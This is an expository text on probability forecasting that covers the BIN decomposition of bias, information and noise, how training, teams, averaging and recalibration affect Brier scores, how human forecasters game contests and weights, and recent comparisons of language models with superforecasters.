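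An analyst with 25 resolved forecasts a year would need two and a half years to detect a ten-point error in her probabilities, even if she said 80% every time and the questions were unrelated. Related questions lengthen the wait, because ten forecasts about one crisis may provide little more information than one. Until she has enough results, a correction curve fitted to her whole group's forecasts is a better guide than one fitted only to hers.

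## Which errors each method removes

An organization can train its forecasters, average their forecasts and recalibrate the average. Each step lowers the Brier score, but if two of them remove the same errors, doing both helps little more than doing one. To find out which errors a method removes, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, including Mellers and Tetlock, built a statistical model called BIN and applied it to the GJP's forecasts (*Bias, Information, Noise*, 2021).

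### Two flips of a coin

In one example, someone flips a fair coin twice in each round of a game, and forecasters estimate the chance that both flips come up heads, which happens in 25% of rounds. Scores are on the 0 to 1 scale.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | always 25% | 0.188 |
| Also sees the first flip | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Sees nothing and thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time | always 36% | 0.200 |
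| Sees a flip of another coin and takes it for the first flip | 0% or 50% | 0.250 |

Seeing the first flip gives a forecaster information. Misjudging the coin causes bias, making the forecasts too high on average. Watching the wrong coin adds noise, which is variation in the forecasts unrelated to the outcome.

The forecaster who saw the first flip and the one who saw the wrong coin both say 0% half the time and 50% half the time, so an analyst can distinguish them only by comparing many forecasts with the outcomes. For the same reason, an analyst can't tell whether a single wrong forecast was due to bias or noise.

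### The model step by step

As in the partial-information model, an event happens if all the evidence for and against it adds up to a positive total, Z\*. This hidden total includes evidence that will appear only later. Across events, Z\* follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average set by the base rate. If 19% of events happen, the average is about −0.89.

Each forecaster forms her own total, Z, from the signals she has picked up. Some are relevant to the event and some aren't, and she can't tell which. The model defines the three components by comparing the two totals over many events:

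- bias μ = average of Z − average of Z\*
- information γ = covariance of Z and Z\*
- noise δ = variance of Z − γ

Covariance measures how strongly two numbers rise and fall together. If a forecaster sees part of the relevant evidence and adds nothing to it, the variance of her total equals its covariance with Z\*, so her noise is zero. Any variance beyond that covariance must come from irrelevant signals. In the coin game, too, the forecasts of the person who saw the first flip have a variance equal to their covariance with the outcome, 0.0625.

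She then reports

p = Φ(Z / √(1 − γ)),

where Φ turns a position on the normal curve into a probability. The square root is the spread of the evidence she hasn't seen, so the more she knows, the closer her forecasts come to 0% or 100%.

Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the forecaster knows everything. Noise has no upper limit. According to the guide to BINtools, the software for fitting the model, a noise of 1 means that forecasters use as many irrelevant signals as there are relevant ones in total.

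The model assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. A forecaster who knew about them would correct for them, and her forecasts would look exactly like those of an unbiased, noise-free forecaster with less information.

The GJP's untrained volunteers had noise of 0.91 and information of 0.34. With that much noise, a forecaster whose valid evidence supports a 27% chance would say 71% if irrelevant signals pushed her up by one standard deviation, and 4% if they pushed her down by one.

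### Dividing a gain among three causes

A training course may change bias, information and noise at once, and the effect of changing one depends on the other two. Satopää and colleagues show this with forecasters who know nothing and randomly forecast 0% or 100% for events that happen half the time. Their Brier score is 0.5, and a treatment that gave them perfect information and removed all their noise would bring it to 0.

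If forecasters get the information first, their score doesn't improve, because the noise masks the information. Removing the noise then improves the score by the full 0.5. If the noise is removed first, the forecasters say 50% every time and score 0.25, and the information then improves the score by another 0.25. Removing noise therefore improves the score by either 0.5 or 0.25, depending on the order.

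Satopää and colleagues average over all six possible orders of the three components. The results are called Shapley values, after a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings. Here noise reduction gets 0.375 and information 0.125. The shares always add up to the whole gain, but each can differ from the gain from removing only that kind of error. For the GJP's untrained volunteers, noise reduction accounts for 50% of the improvement needed for a perfect score, bias reduction for 33% and information for 16%. In the model, removing their noise alone would lower the score by only about 38%.

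### What training, teams and selection removed

Satopää and colleagues used yes-or-no questions that were open for at most 180 days and analyzed the forecasts that stood 30 days before each one resolved. They reversed some questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. Bias therefore means expecting change too often or too rarely. The last three columns of the table show how much each component contributed to the gain, as a percentage of the comparison group's expected score.

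| Comparison | Brier score, 0 to 1 scale | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, people working alone | 0.21 → 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training, teams | 0.18 → 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Alone → team, untrained | 0.22 → 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Alone → team, trained | 0.19 → 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained team → superforecasters | 0.14 → 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
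| Untrained alone → superforecasters | 0.19 → 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

For people working alone, nearly all the benefit of training came from lower noise, which fell from 0.91 to 0.70 (95% interval for the difference, 0.13 to 0.29). Information stayed at 0.34, and bias barely changed.

This is surprising, because the GJP had designed the course to correct biases such as neglecting the base rate. About 19% of the changes in question happened, but both trained and untrained volunteers forecast as if the base rate were 33%. Forecasting 19% every time would have scored about 0.15, better than either group, though nobody knew the 19% figure in advance. Satopää and colleagues suggest that starting from a base rate makes forecasts steadier even when it doesn't move them in the right direction on average. Training may also have helped people turn a vague feeling such as "very likely" into a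 number more consistently, once they understood that 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and 90% only 9 to 1.

Working in a team reduced noise by a similar amount, but it also reduced bias and added information. Team members could see and challenge each other's forecasts, and the GJP had warned them about groupthink. Lower bias helped teams more when the outcome was far off, and added information helped more as the outcome approached and there was more news to share.

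Superforecasters had the most information (0.60), the least noise (0.28) and almost no bias, except that their forecasts became too extreme in the last ten days. More of their advantage came from making fewer random errors than from noticing clues that others miss, which is the usual explanation. The GJP partly selected them for low noise, since people whose forecasts vary at random rarely finish in the top 2%.

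### What averaging and recalibration removed

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a companion paper by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, applies the same model to ways of combining forecasts. It treats the combined forecast as if it came from one more forecaster and compares that forecaster with the typical member of the crowd.

Averaging the probabilities of untrained people working alone reduced noise, which improved their score by 0.07. It also worsened bias and lost some information, which reduced the gain by 0.02, to about 0.05. Bias worsened because averaging pulls probabilities towards 50%, and these people were already too close to 50% on events that rarely happen. Averaging on the probit scale avoided almost all of this loss, because it reduced noise and left bias and information essentially unchanged.

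Increasing the crowd from 5 to 75 untrained people brought a small further gain, nearly all from lower noise. This is expected, because averaging the forecasts of five people with unrelated errors already cancels 80% of their noise.

Methods that go beyond averaging forecasts improved all three components. In the second season, prediction markets did best among the methods that need no past results, and were especially good at drawing out information. *The Good Judgment Project*, an earlier study of more than 2,000 forecasters by Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, also found that teams and markets beat averages of individual forecasts.

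For methods that do use past results, Satopää and colleagues tested three steps from the GJP's algorithm, separately and together: dropping old forecasts, weighting people by accuracy and frequency of updating, and recalibrating the average with a straight line on the probit scale. They fitted each version on all questions but one, scored it on the one left out, and repeated this for every question. Recalibration alone did about as well as any combination. When they used all three steps, recalibration accounted for essentially all the bias reduction and most of the gain in information, while dropping old forecasts and weighting people each accounted for about half of the noise reduction.

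Recalibration only relabels forecasts, so it can't add information, but it can raise the information measured by the BIN model, which depends partly on how boldly people forecast. If an untrained volunteer made every forecast 1.5 times as far from 50% on the probit scale, her measured information would rise from 0.34 to 0.46 and her measured noise would double. Averaging forecasts leaves little noise, so stretching the average in this way mostly raises measured information. The gain is real because stretching undoes the caution that averaging adds, but it comes from evidence the forecasters already had.

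Recalibration also added noise when the outcome was still far in the future, especially for untrained teams, for which the researchers had the least data. They suspect overfitting, meaning that the fitted curve partly reflected chance patterns in past questions. A plain average can't overfit because it has no parameters to fit.

For superforecasters, averaging performed about as well as any other method. Other methods did better only close to the outcome, and most differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters had already shared most of what they knew, so their remaining disagreement was mostly noise. The modest exponents that the GJP used for superforecasters fit this conclusion.

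When an event is far off and few people have special knowledge about it, Satopää and colleagues recommend giving ordinary forecasters the relevant base rates and then averaging their forecasts. Closer to the event, they recommend giving everyone the same information before averaging or, where that isn't possible, using a method that can combine what each person knows.

### Why the gains do not add up

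Training and averaging both work mainly by reducing noise, so a group that averages has less to gain from training. The size of the overlap depends on whether people make the same mistakes. If the noise of any two forecasters has a correlation of r, the noise left in an average of n people is

noise left = δ × (r + (1 − r)/n).

With independent errors, r is 0 and the noise in the average shrinks to δ/n. That is 0.91/50, or 0.018, for 50 untrained people and 0.70/50, or 0.014, for 50 trained people. Training lowers one person's noise by 0.21 but lowers the average's noise by only 0.004.

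Averaging leaves more noise when people's errors are correlated. If the correlation r is 0.2, an invented but plausible value, the average of 50 untrained people still has a noise of 0.197. The noise for trained people depends on which errors the course reduces. Their average has a noise of 0.151 if the course cuts shared and personal errors in the same proportion, but 0.192 if it cuts only personal errors.

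The table uses the model's formula to convert these figures into Brier scores. Only noise changes, because bias and information stay at the untrained volunteers' levels and everyone is assumed to have the same valid evidence.

| Forecast | Noise, untrained → trained | Brier score, untrained → trained | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.91 → 0.70 | 0.242 → 0.227 | 0.015 |
| Average of 3, independent errors | 0.30 → 0.23 | 0.190 → 0.182 | 0.008 |
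| Average of 50, independent errors | 0.018 → 0.014 | 0.1522 → 0.1516 | 0.0007 |
| Average of 50, correlated errors, training cuts both kinds | 0.197 → 0.151 | 0.177 → 0.172 | 0.006 |
| Average of 50, correlated errors, training cuts personal errors only | 0.197 → 0.192 | 0.1774 → 0.1769 | 0.0005 |

A course that is well worth an hour for an analyst working alone may thus barely improve the forecasts of a crowd of 50. A panel of three gets more than half of the benefit that the lone analyst does.

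The GJP's results suggest that forecasters' errors are correlated. In the model, averaging 50 untrained people would improve the score by 0.09 if their errors were independent and by 0.064 if their errors were correlated at r = 0.2. The companion study found an improvement of 0.07 from lower noise, which is closer to the second figure. This comparison is rough, because the two studies treated extreme forecasts differently, and it doesn't show which errors the course removes. A lesson on comparison classes might improve the average by stopping a whole group from overreacting to the same headline. But teaching everyone the same method could make their remaining errors more alike, and Satopää and colleagues warn that reducing noise can make forecasters interpret evidence too uniformly.

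The 10% gain that Tetlock and colleagues credited to training can't simply be added to the 35% they credited to better aggregation, because the 35% is measured against a plain average, which already removes much of the noise that the training course reduces. Much of the 35% probably comes from correcting bias and excessive caution, which the course hardly changed. So training probably overlaps more with averaging than with the statistical corrections that follow it.

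Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, measured the overlap between the two methods directly, using a language model instead of people. They trained the model on 7,076 questions about news events, rewarding it for a good Brier score, and tested it on 965 others. They ran it five times on each test question and scored both a single forecast and the median of the five.

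| | Untrained | Trained | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast | 0.1867 | 0.1655 | 0.0212 |
| Median of five | 0.1788 | 0.1610 | 0.0178 |
| Gain from the median | 0.0079 | 0.0045 | |

If the gains from training and from taking the median had added up, the trained model's median would have scored 0.1576 instead of 0.1610. About 84% of the gain from training remained after taking the median, and 64% to 80% remained with four other scoring rules as the reward. The gains overlapped little, partly because this training mostly reduced bias and added information, which taking a median of one model's answers can't do. The GJP's course mostly reduced noise, so its gain should overlap more with the gain from averaging.

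### How random the noise is

In the BIN model, noise is the variation in forecasts that information doesn't explain, so some of it may be systematic. Overconfidence is the clearest example. Satopää and colleagues count it as noise because random errors spread forecasts out too far, which makes them look overconfident. They use "bias" only for forecasts that are too high or too low overall. But a recalibration curve can correct overconfidence, even though the model counts it as noise. The drop in overconfidence that Moore and colleagues found among trained people would also appear in the model as lower noise.

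In the model, applying an ideal curve to each person's forecasts would lower untrained people's scores from 0.242 to 0.145 and trained people's from 0.226 to 0.143, which removes about nine tenths of the advantage of training. That is hard to reconcile with Mellers and colleagues, who found stronger evidence that training improved resolution than that it improved calibration. The curve is also implausible, because it would turn an untrained person's 90% chance of change into 30%.

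The model probably exaggerates how noisy people were. It gives untrained people working alone an expected Brier score of 0.242, but they actually scored 0.21. The gap is wider on the questions used for the comparison with superforecasters, about 0.245 against 0.19. One reason may be that Satopää and colleagues changed forecasts of 0% to 0.01%, because 0% has no finite value on the probit scale. On that scale, 0.01% is as far from 1% as 1% is from 18%, but the two forecasts get almost the same Brier score when the event doesn't happen. If untrained people said 0% more often than trained people, the model's estimate of their noise would be a good deal higher, even though saying 0% usually didn't worsen their scores.

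The model can also count lasting differences between people as noise. It gives everyone in a group the same expected bias, so if half of them always forecast too high and the other half too low, it estimates little bias and a lot of noise. Averaging would cancel these errors, but a separate correction curve for each person would also remove them.

Satopää and colleagues also assume that questions are independent and share one base rate. A shared base rate is hard to justify for a tournament that asked about both wars and bond yields, though counting every "yes" as a change from the status quo makes it more reasonable. They acknowledge that the noise term might absorb effects the model leaves out, or that the model might fit the trained group better than the untrained one.

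They offer several reasons to trust the model anyway. In simulations, the method recovered the true values reasonably well, even when questions were moderately related or the hidden totals didn't follow a normal curve. Removing either bias or noise from the model made it predict the GJP's data less well. They also ran a small experiment in which people predicted whether computer players would cooperate or defect in a repeated game. Some people saw twice as many past rounds, some saw a few moves switched at random, and some saw cooperation switched to defection but never the reverse. The model correctly detected the added information, noise and bias.

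The experiment shows that the model can distinguish the three when researchers create them separately, but not that real forecasters' errors can be separated as clearly. The partial-information model in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* assumed calibrated forecasters, which excluded noise. The BIN model allows for both noise and differences in information, and noise was the larger of the two for the GJP's ordinary volunteers. Differences in information could be larger in an agency whose analysts have access to different secrets.

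## Strategic reporting by forecasters

The Brier score encourages honest reports only from forecasters who want the lowest expected score, and many want to finish near the top. Public forecasting sites rank their users. The Good Judgment Project paid for its superforecasters to travel to a conference, as Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) note in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. A forecaster who cares about rank can gain by reporting a probability she doesn't believe, which distorts the numbers that others then average, weight or recalibrate.

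Satopää and colleagues, who built the BIN model, suggest how forecasters might report strategically. A forecaster might believe an event has a 5% chance but report 0.5%. Her Brier score, on the 0 to 1 scale where lower is better, is then 0.000025 instead of 0.0025 if the event doesn't happen, and 0.990 instead of 0.903 if it does. Her expected score worsens by (0.05 − 0.005)², or about 0.002. But by her own estimate, she has a 95% chance of beating an honest rival with the same belief.

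After ten such independent questions, she is still ahead if none of the events has happened, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. She loses as much when one event happens as she gains on 35 questions without one, so her lead is unlikely to last.

| Questions | Chance that she is ahead of an honest rival |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 100 | 12% |

In a large contest, though, a 12% chance of finishing first is very good. If she and 99 others all report 5% every time, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of winning the random draw that breaks the tie. If she alone exaggerates, she has a 12% chance of winning outright, even after 100 questions. Real forecasters don't all agree, and some of her rivals may exaggerate too, so her actual advantage would be smaller.

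### What the theory predicts

In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), Lichtendahl and Winkler modelled forecasters who care about both their proper score and beating a rival, and showed that they should typically report probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than they believe. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and her rival reports 90%. If she reports 80%, she thinks she has only a 20% chance of beating her rival, because she wins only if the event doesn't happen. Reporting 95% raises that chance to 80%, because she then wins if the event happens.

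Exaggeration makes well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. Lichtendahl and Winkler also showed that a decision maker can still get calibrated probabilities by adjusting for it properly. To do that, she has to know how much each forecaster exaggerates.

In *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied contests in which everyone has the same information and only the best score wins. They proved that with enough forecasters, everyone reports 0% or 100% on every question in equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own reports. The share of forecasters who report 100% on a question matches the event's true probability. If 1,000 people believe that a single event has a 70% chance, about 700 report 100% and about 300 report 0%. The plain average is still about 70%, but extremizing it with an exponent of 1.5 would give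 78%, and the average log odds would be undefined.

Honest reporting is not always the best strategy in a forecasting contest, even one with many questions, though some researchers have assumed it is. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample. One forecaster knows that each event has a 90% chance of going a particular way, while everyone else knows nothing and says 50%. However many questions there are, she is more likely to win if she reports 70% than if she reports 90%. Her knowledge gives her such a large lead that she can lose only if many outcomes are surprising, and moderate forecasts lose fewer points on those outcomes.

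In a contest of 12 questions, a forecaster who is 70% confident in each answer and reports 70% will beat the people who say 50% if she gets at most four wrong, which has a 72% chance. If she reports 60%, she can get five wrong and still beat them, and her chance rises to 88%. Hedging would still be her best strategy in a contest with hundreds of questions, but she would gain almost nothing from it because she would almost certainly win either way.

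Monroe and colleagues also proved that two forecasters will report nearly what they believe if both have a reasonable chance of winning and neither can predict the other's reports well. They conjecture that this is no longer true with more than two good forecasters, because each then has to beat the luckiest of the others and so has a reason to exaggerate. Forecasters who are far behind also have a reason to exaggerate.

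### What forecasters have done

Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning contests, held one in 2017 to predict the US college basketball tournament. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, told Kaggle that he had chosen his entry strategically. He modelled the games, then modelled what his competitors were likely to submit, and searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

The evidence about superforecasters is less direct. Satopää and colleagues found that superforecaster teams were more biased than ordinary trained teams only in the last ten days before a question resolved. In that period, the superforecaster teams' average forecast fell below the base rate, while the ordinary teams' did not. The researchers suspect, but can't be sure, that some superforecasters reported 0% in order to win, even though a week remained for surprises.

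There are other possible explanations. Someone who believes 1% and rounds it to 0% worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0001, so she may not bother to distinguish the two. The BIN model measures bias on the probit scale, where the same rounding is a very large change. Satopää and colleagues also report that, of the events that superforecasters gave an average probability below 5% five days before resolution, about 1% happened, while none of the corresponding events for the trained teams did. But their main comparison used 140 questions, so 1% is probably only one or two events. And if 1% of such events happen, forecasts below 5% are not obviously too low.

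Forecasters also have a reason to hide what they know, since a comment that explains a good forecast helps their rivals. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found that five of the top ten users on Metaculus had commented on 6% or fewer of the questions they forecast. One top-ten forecaster told them that commenting so little was partly deliberate, especially in tournaments with prize money. People can spread false information too. In 2017 an unknown outfit called Delphi Analytica published a poll showing the musician Kid Rock ahead in a US Senate race, and the price of a bet on his opponent fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 cents within a day. Nobody has established whether the poll's creators meant to profit from the bets.

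Sempere and Lawsen also simulated tournaments to see how much exaggeration improves a forecaster's chance of ranking highly. In one with ten yes-or-no questions, some skilled forecasters changed their forecast on the question nearest 50% to either 0% or 100%, chosen at random. They reached the top five more often than anyone else. Skilled forecasters who reported honestly reached it less often than unskilled ones, who made larger errors and sometimes got lucky. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, also found in simulations that the winner of a large tournament is less likely to be one of the best forecasters than we might expect. A leaderboard based on a few questions is therefore a poor way to choose whom to trust, even if everyone is honest.

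### A score that rewards forecasting early events

A badly designed score can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs, even if they don't care about rank. Sempere and Lawsen found such a flaw on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open and on similar platforms. These sites average a forecaster's daily scores over the days a question was open. If the event happens early, the question closes, and the forecaster's score for it is based on only those few days.

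In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in the next two weeks. Otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves "no". If the event happens, a forecaster's report q for the first two weeks makes up her whole score. If it doesn't, the same report counts for only 2/52 of her score, and she can switch to 0% for the remaining 50 weeks. She therefore does best to minimize

0.1 × (1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q²,

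which gives q = 74%, though she believes 10%.

In general, if an error counts w times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't, the best report has w times the true odds. Here w is 26, so odds of 1 to 9 become 26 to 9. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) reports that forecasters who prefer earlier rewards also overstate the chance of events that would settle a question soon. A leading user of the forecasting site CSET-Foretell gave an example in a comment on whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against a big technology company. A "yes" would earn many points, but a "no" was likely to come only years later, when the user would no longer care.

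This matters for the evidence on extremizing, because IARPA's contest also averaged scores over the days a question was open. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the flaw to IARPA during the ACE programme, but that other participants voted against fixing it. The flaw can make extremizing look better than it is. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening and can happen only in the first half of the period. Raising the forecast from 60% to 75% improves the flawed score from 0.168 to 0.15, but would worsen a proper score from 0.24 to 0.2625. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect on the GJP's results was small. That seems right, because the flaw rewards higher forecasts of events that could happen early, while extremizing mostly lowers forecasts of events that never happen.

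Metaculus fixes this by dividing the score by the number of days the question was scheduled to stay open. Questions that resolve early are then worth less, which confuses new users.

### Contests that make honesty pay

Paying every forecaster according to a proper score would remove the incentive to misreport for a higher rank, but many small payments attract less attention than one big prize and cost more to administer. Witkowski and colleagues proved that no single-prize contest can make honest reporting strictly the best strategy if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. Such a contest has finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports, so some false reports must give the same chance of winning as the honest one.

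They therefore added chance. In their Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF), forecaster i wins the prize for a single question with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (Sᵢ − average of the others' scores),

where n is the number of forecasters and S is 1 minus the Brier score on the 0 to 1 scale. Suppose three people say 60%, 70% and 90%, and the event happens. Their scores are 0.84, 0.91 and 0.99, and their chances of winning are 30%, 33% and 37%. Each person's chance rises in proportion to her own score and she can't change the others' scores, so she does best to maximize her expected score, which means being honest. The idea of measuring each forecaster against the others' average comes from Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004).

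The drawback is that luck largely decides who wins. In a contest with 100 people, even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2% chance of winning a lottery. Witkowski and colleagues therefore offer a second version for contests with many questions, which runs a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. With enough questions, this version almost certainly picks the best forecaster. It rewards honesty as long as forecasters can't learn anything about one question from the outcome of another. That condition often fails in geopolitics, where one crisis can affect many questions.

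The lottery method can also need a very large number of questions to identify the best forecaster. Suppose one person in a group of ten has an average Brier score of 0.10 and the others have 0.20. Over 100 questions she would expect to win 11.0 lotteries and each of the others 9.9, but luck typically moves each total by about three. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) proves that the number of questions needed grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of forecasters. The number grows only in proportion to log n if forecasters are honest and the top scorer wins. The proof implies that for a large crowd, (n/4) × ln n questions are too few for the lottery method even if one forecaster is always right and all the others are always wrong. With 2,000 forecasters that is about 3,800 questions. The GJP's volunteers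 answered a little over 500 in four years.

The same paper offers a compromise that needs about as few questions as picking the top scorer and keeps reports nearly honest. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOMAC* that, as far as they know, no meaningful competition has used either design, partly because organizers dislike choosing winners at random.

Srinivasan and colleagues propose scoring forecasters against the best weighted average of their peers' forecasts, with weights fitted to the outcomes, instead of against the outcomes directly. If an event with a 5% chance happens, someone who said 6% loses little under this method. On real forecasting data, these scores predicted later performance better than the usual scores did. But Srinivasan and colleagues haven't proved that the method makes forecasters report honestly, and it might penalize someone who knows something that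 the others don't.

Organizers also have cheaper ways to discourage strategic reporting. Monroe and colleagues suggest showing less on the leaderboard, since forecasters can't protect or chase a lead they don't know about. Sempere and Lawsen suggest paying a group according to its joint score, which gives members a reason to share information. Lichtendahl and Winkler also proposed joint scoring rules and proved that theirs are strictly proper.

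### Reporting the inverse of a correction

Statistical correction creates a different incentive if the organizer scores people on the corrected number. Suppose the organizer passes each report q through a curve c and scores c(q). On the 0 to 1 scale, someone who believes p has an expected score of

(c(q) − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when c(q) = p. She should therefore report the inverse of the correction, c⁻¹(p). If c raises the odds to the power a, the best report has odds equal to the odds of p raised to the power 1/a. With an exponent of 1.5, someone who believes 80% should report 72%, which the curve turns back into 80%. The correction then achieves nothing.

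Refitting the curve makes the problem worse. Suppose the group's 80% beliefs come true 89% of the time, so an exponent of 1.5 is right for honest reports. Once forecasters start reporting 72% instead, events forecast at 72% happen 89% of the time, and the analyst raises the exponent to 2.25. The best report for the same belief then falls to 65%. The next refit raises the exponent to about 3.4 and lowers the best report to 60%. Reports drift towards 50%, while the published forecast stays at 80%.

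Forecasters who trust the correction curve have no reason to change their reports. Someone who accepts that her 80% really means 89% will change her belief to 89%. Because the curve corrects 80% to 89%, she still reports 80%, and the correction works as intended. Strategic reporting comes from forecasters who know about the curve and think it is wrong for them.

An organizer can avoid these problems by scoring the raw reports and correcting them only afterwards. Forecasters then get the best expected score by reporting honestly, whatever correction is applied later. The GJP did this, showing volunteers scores for their own uncorrected forecasts. But no scoring rule removes a forecaster's wish to influence the reader. An analyst who wants a minister to read "80%", and who knows that her office will move her number further from 50%, still has a reason to report 72%.

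Scoring raw reports doesn't remove the incentive to distort them for a higher rank. A curve fitted to past reports can correct steady exaggeration without anyone knowing its cause. If everyone multiplies their log odds by 1.5 to stand out, the fitted slope is divided by 1.5. But the curve can miscorrect reports if the exaggeration changes. For example, if the organizer abolishes the prize, reports become more moderate and the old curve makes them too cautious. A single curve also can't correct both leaders who hedge and people behind them who exaggerate.

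Exaggeration can even help an organization that only takes plain averages, because the forecasters have already done some of the extremizing. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 paper co-authored by Lichtendahl showing that, under one model, the average of strategic reports is more accurate than the average of honest ones. They add that better methods of combining forecasts can make use of honest reports.

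### Gaming the weights

Weighting forecasters by their past performance rewards anything that improves their records, including tricks. Forecasters will use such tricks only if they want influence, or if the same record also earns them a title or a prize.

The most obvious strategy is to choose easy questions. Sempere and Lawsen proved that a forecaster with an average Brier score of p(1 − p) should avoid every question whose true chance lies between p and 1 − p, even if she knows that chance exactly. With an average of 0.09, for example, she should answer only questions with a chance below 10% or above 90%. Any forecast between 30% and 70% would worsen her average whatever the outcome.

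Comparing a forecaster with other people on the same question, as the GJP's standardized scores do, removes most but not all of her incentive to choose questions that help her score. If the crowd's forecast is 5% and she knows the event won't happen, she can beat the crowd by only 0.0025. Answering would lower her average lead if she usually does much better. Sempere and Lawsen suggest making everyone answer every question, or assuming that anyone who hasn't answered agrees with the crowd's median. In an organization, the manager can assign the questions.

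Forecasters can gain by copying the crowd when the organizer scores them by adding up their leads over the other forecasters. Suppose two people forecast 40% and 80%, and a third copies their average of 60%. If the event happens, the first two get Brier scores (where lower is better) of 0.36 and 0.04, an average of 0.20, and the copier gets 0.16. If it doesn't happen, they average 0.40 and the copier gets 0.36. The copier leads by 0.04 either way, which is the variance of the two forecasts, without knowing anything about the question. Sempere and Lawsen write that one of them, a top-50 Metaculus user, thought a new user could reach the site's top 100 within a few months by copying the median. Copied forecasts also make the crowd slower to react to news, because copiers rarely come back to update them.

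Contribution weights are a good defence against forecasters who copy the crowd. If a forecaster reports exactly the average of the others' forecasts, the group's forecast is the same with or without her, so her contribution and weight are both zero. The GJP's weights, which depended on accuracy, would have rewarded her, because a crowd's average is usually more accurate than most of its members.

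A forecaster could also open extra accounts and make deliberately bad forecasts with them, so that her main account looks better. Suppose 20 people average 0.20 on a question with a standard deviation of 0.10, and she scores 0.15. Her standardized score is −0.50. If she adds five accounts that each score 0.81, her lead over the average more than triples, but the standard deviation grows too, so her standardized score improves only to −0.66. Comparing everyone with the median instead would almost remove the effect.

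Contribution weights don't prevent this, because a good forecast improves a bad group more than a good one. If four people give the actual outcome 70% and a fifth gives it 90%, her contribution is 0.022, but it rises to 0.062 if she adds two accounts that give the outcome 0%. The reliable defence is to check identities. An agency already knows who its analysts are, and the GJP's two hours of entry tests must have made a second account tedious to open.

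The GJP's final algorithm also gave more weight to people who updated often and spent more time on the website. Volunteers who knew this could have made pointless updates or left a page open. There is no evidence that they did, and the algorithm's designers could keep the details private. But a habit that predicts accuracy may stop doing so once people are rewarded for it. Chen and colleagues found that contribution weights still work when some forecasters are dishonest. This is encouraging, but a fixed share of dishonest forecasters is an easier test than a crowd that adapts to the weights.

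### Whether training resists gaming

Training changes what forecasters believe, but what they report also depends on whether they are rewarded by a proper score or a prize. A trained forecaster who wants to win a prize has the same reason to exaggerate as an untrained one. She may exaggerate more effectively, because she has a better idea of the true probability and of how much exaggerating lowers her expected score.

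No experiment has tested whether training prevents gaming, but two pieces of evidence suggest it doesn't. The superforecasters had taken the same kind of course as the ordinary trained teams, who stayed cautious as deadlines approached. If the superforecasters' late bias was strategic, the course didn't prevent it. The course also teaches forecasters to select questions, which is sensible for someone with limited time, but Sempere and Lawsen describe this as a way to improve a score without improving any forecast.

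Training has the advantage that its benefit doesn't depend on how people used to report. An exponent fitted to honest forecasts can do harm once people begin to exaggerate, but someone who exaggerates a well-informed belief still gives the crowd some of what she knows. The GJP's comparison of trained and untrained people is also fairly safe from gaming, because both groups had the same leader boards and competed for the same title. It would be misleading only if the training changed how much people gamed their scores.

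An organization could test whether training makes forecasters more honest by randomly assigning trained and untrained forecasters to either a payment based on their own proper score or a prize for the top few. If training does make them more honest, the prize would distort the trained group's forecasts less.

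## Correcting and training language models that forecast

Comparing the same people before and after training is hard, because nobody can forget a course and answer the same questions again. The comparison is much easier with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer can run a model on a thousand questions, train it, and run the new version on the same thousand. The developer can also correct the model's probabilities without training it, as an organization can with its human forecasters.

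### How models compare with the best people

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on yes-or-no questions. Half of the score comes from questions about data series, such as whether a share price will rise, and half from questions on prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives October 2025 scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

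For the human side of this comparison, the institute extrapolates from the forecasts superforecasters last made for ForecastBench, in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the matter, but the institute also warns that its own extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

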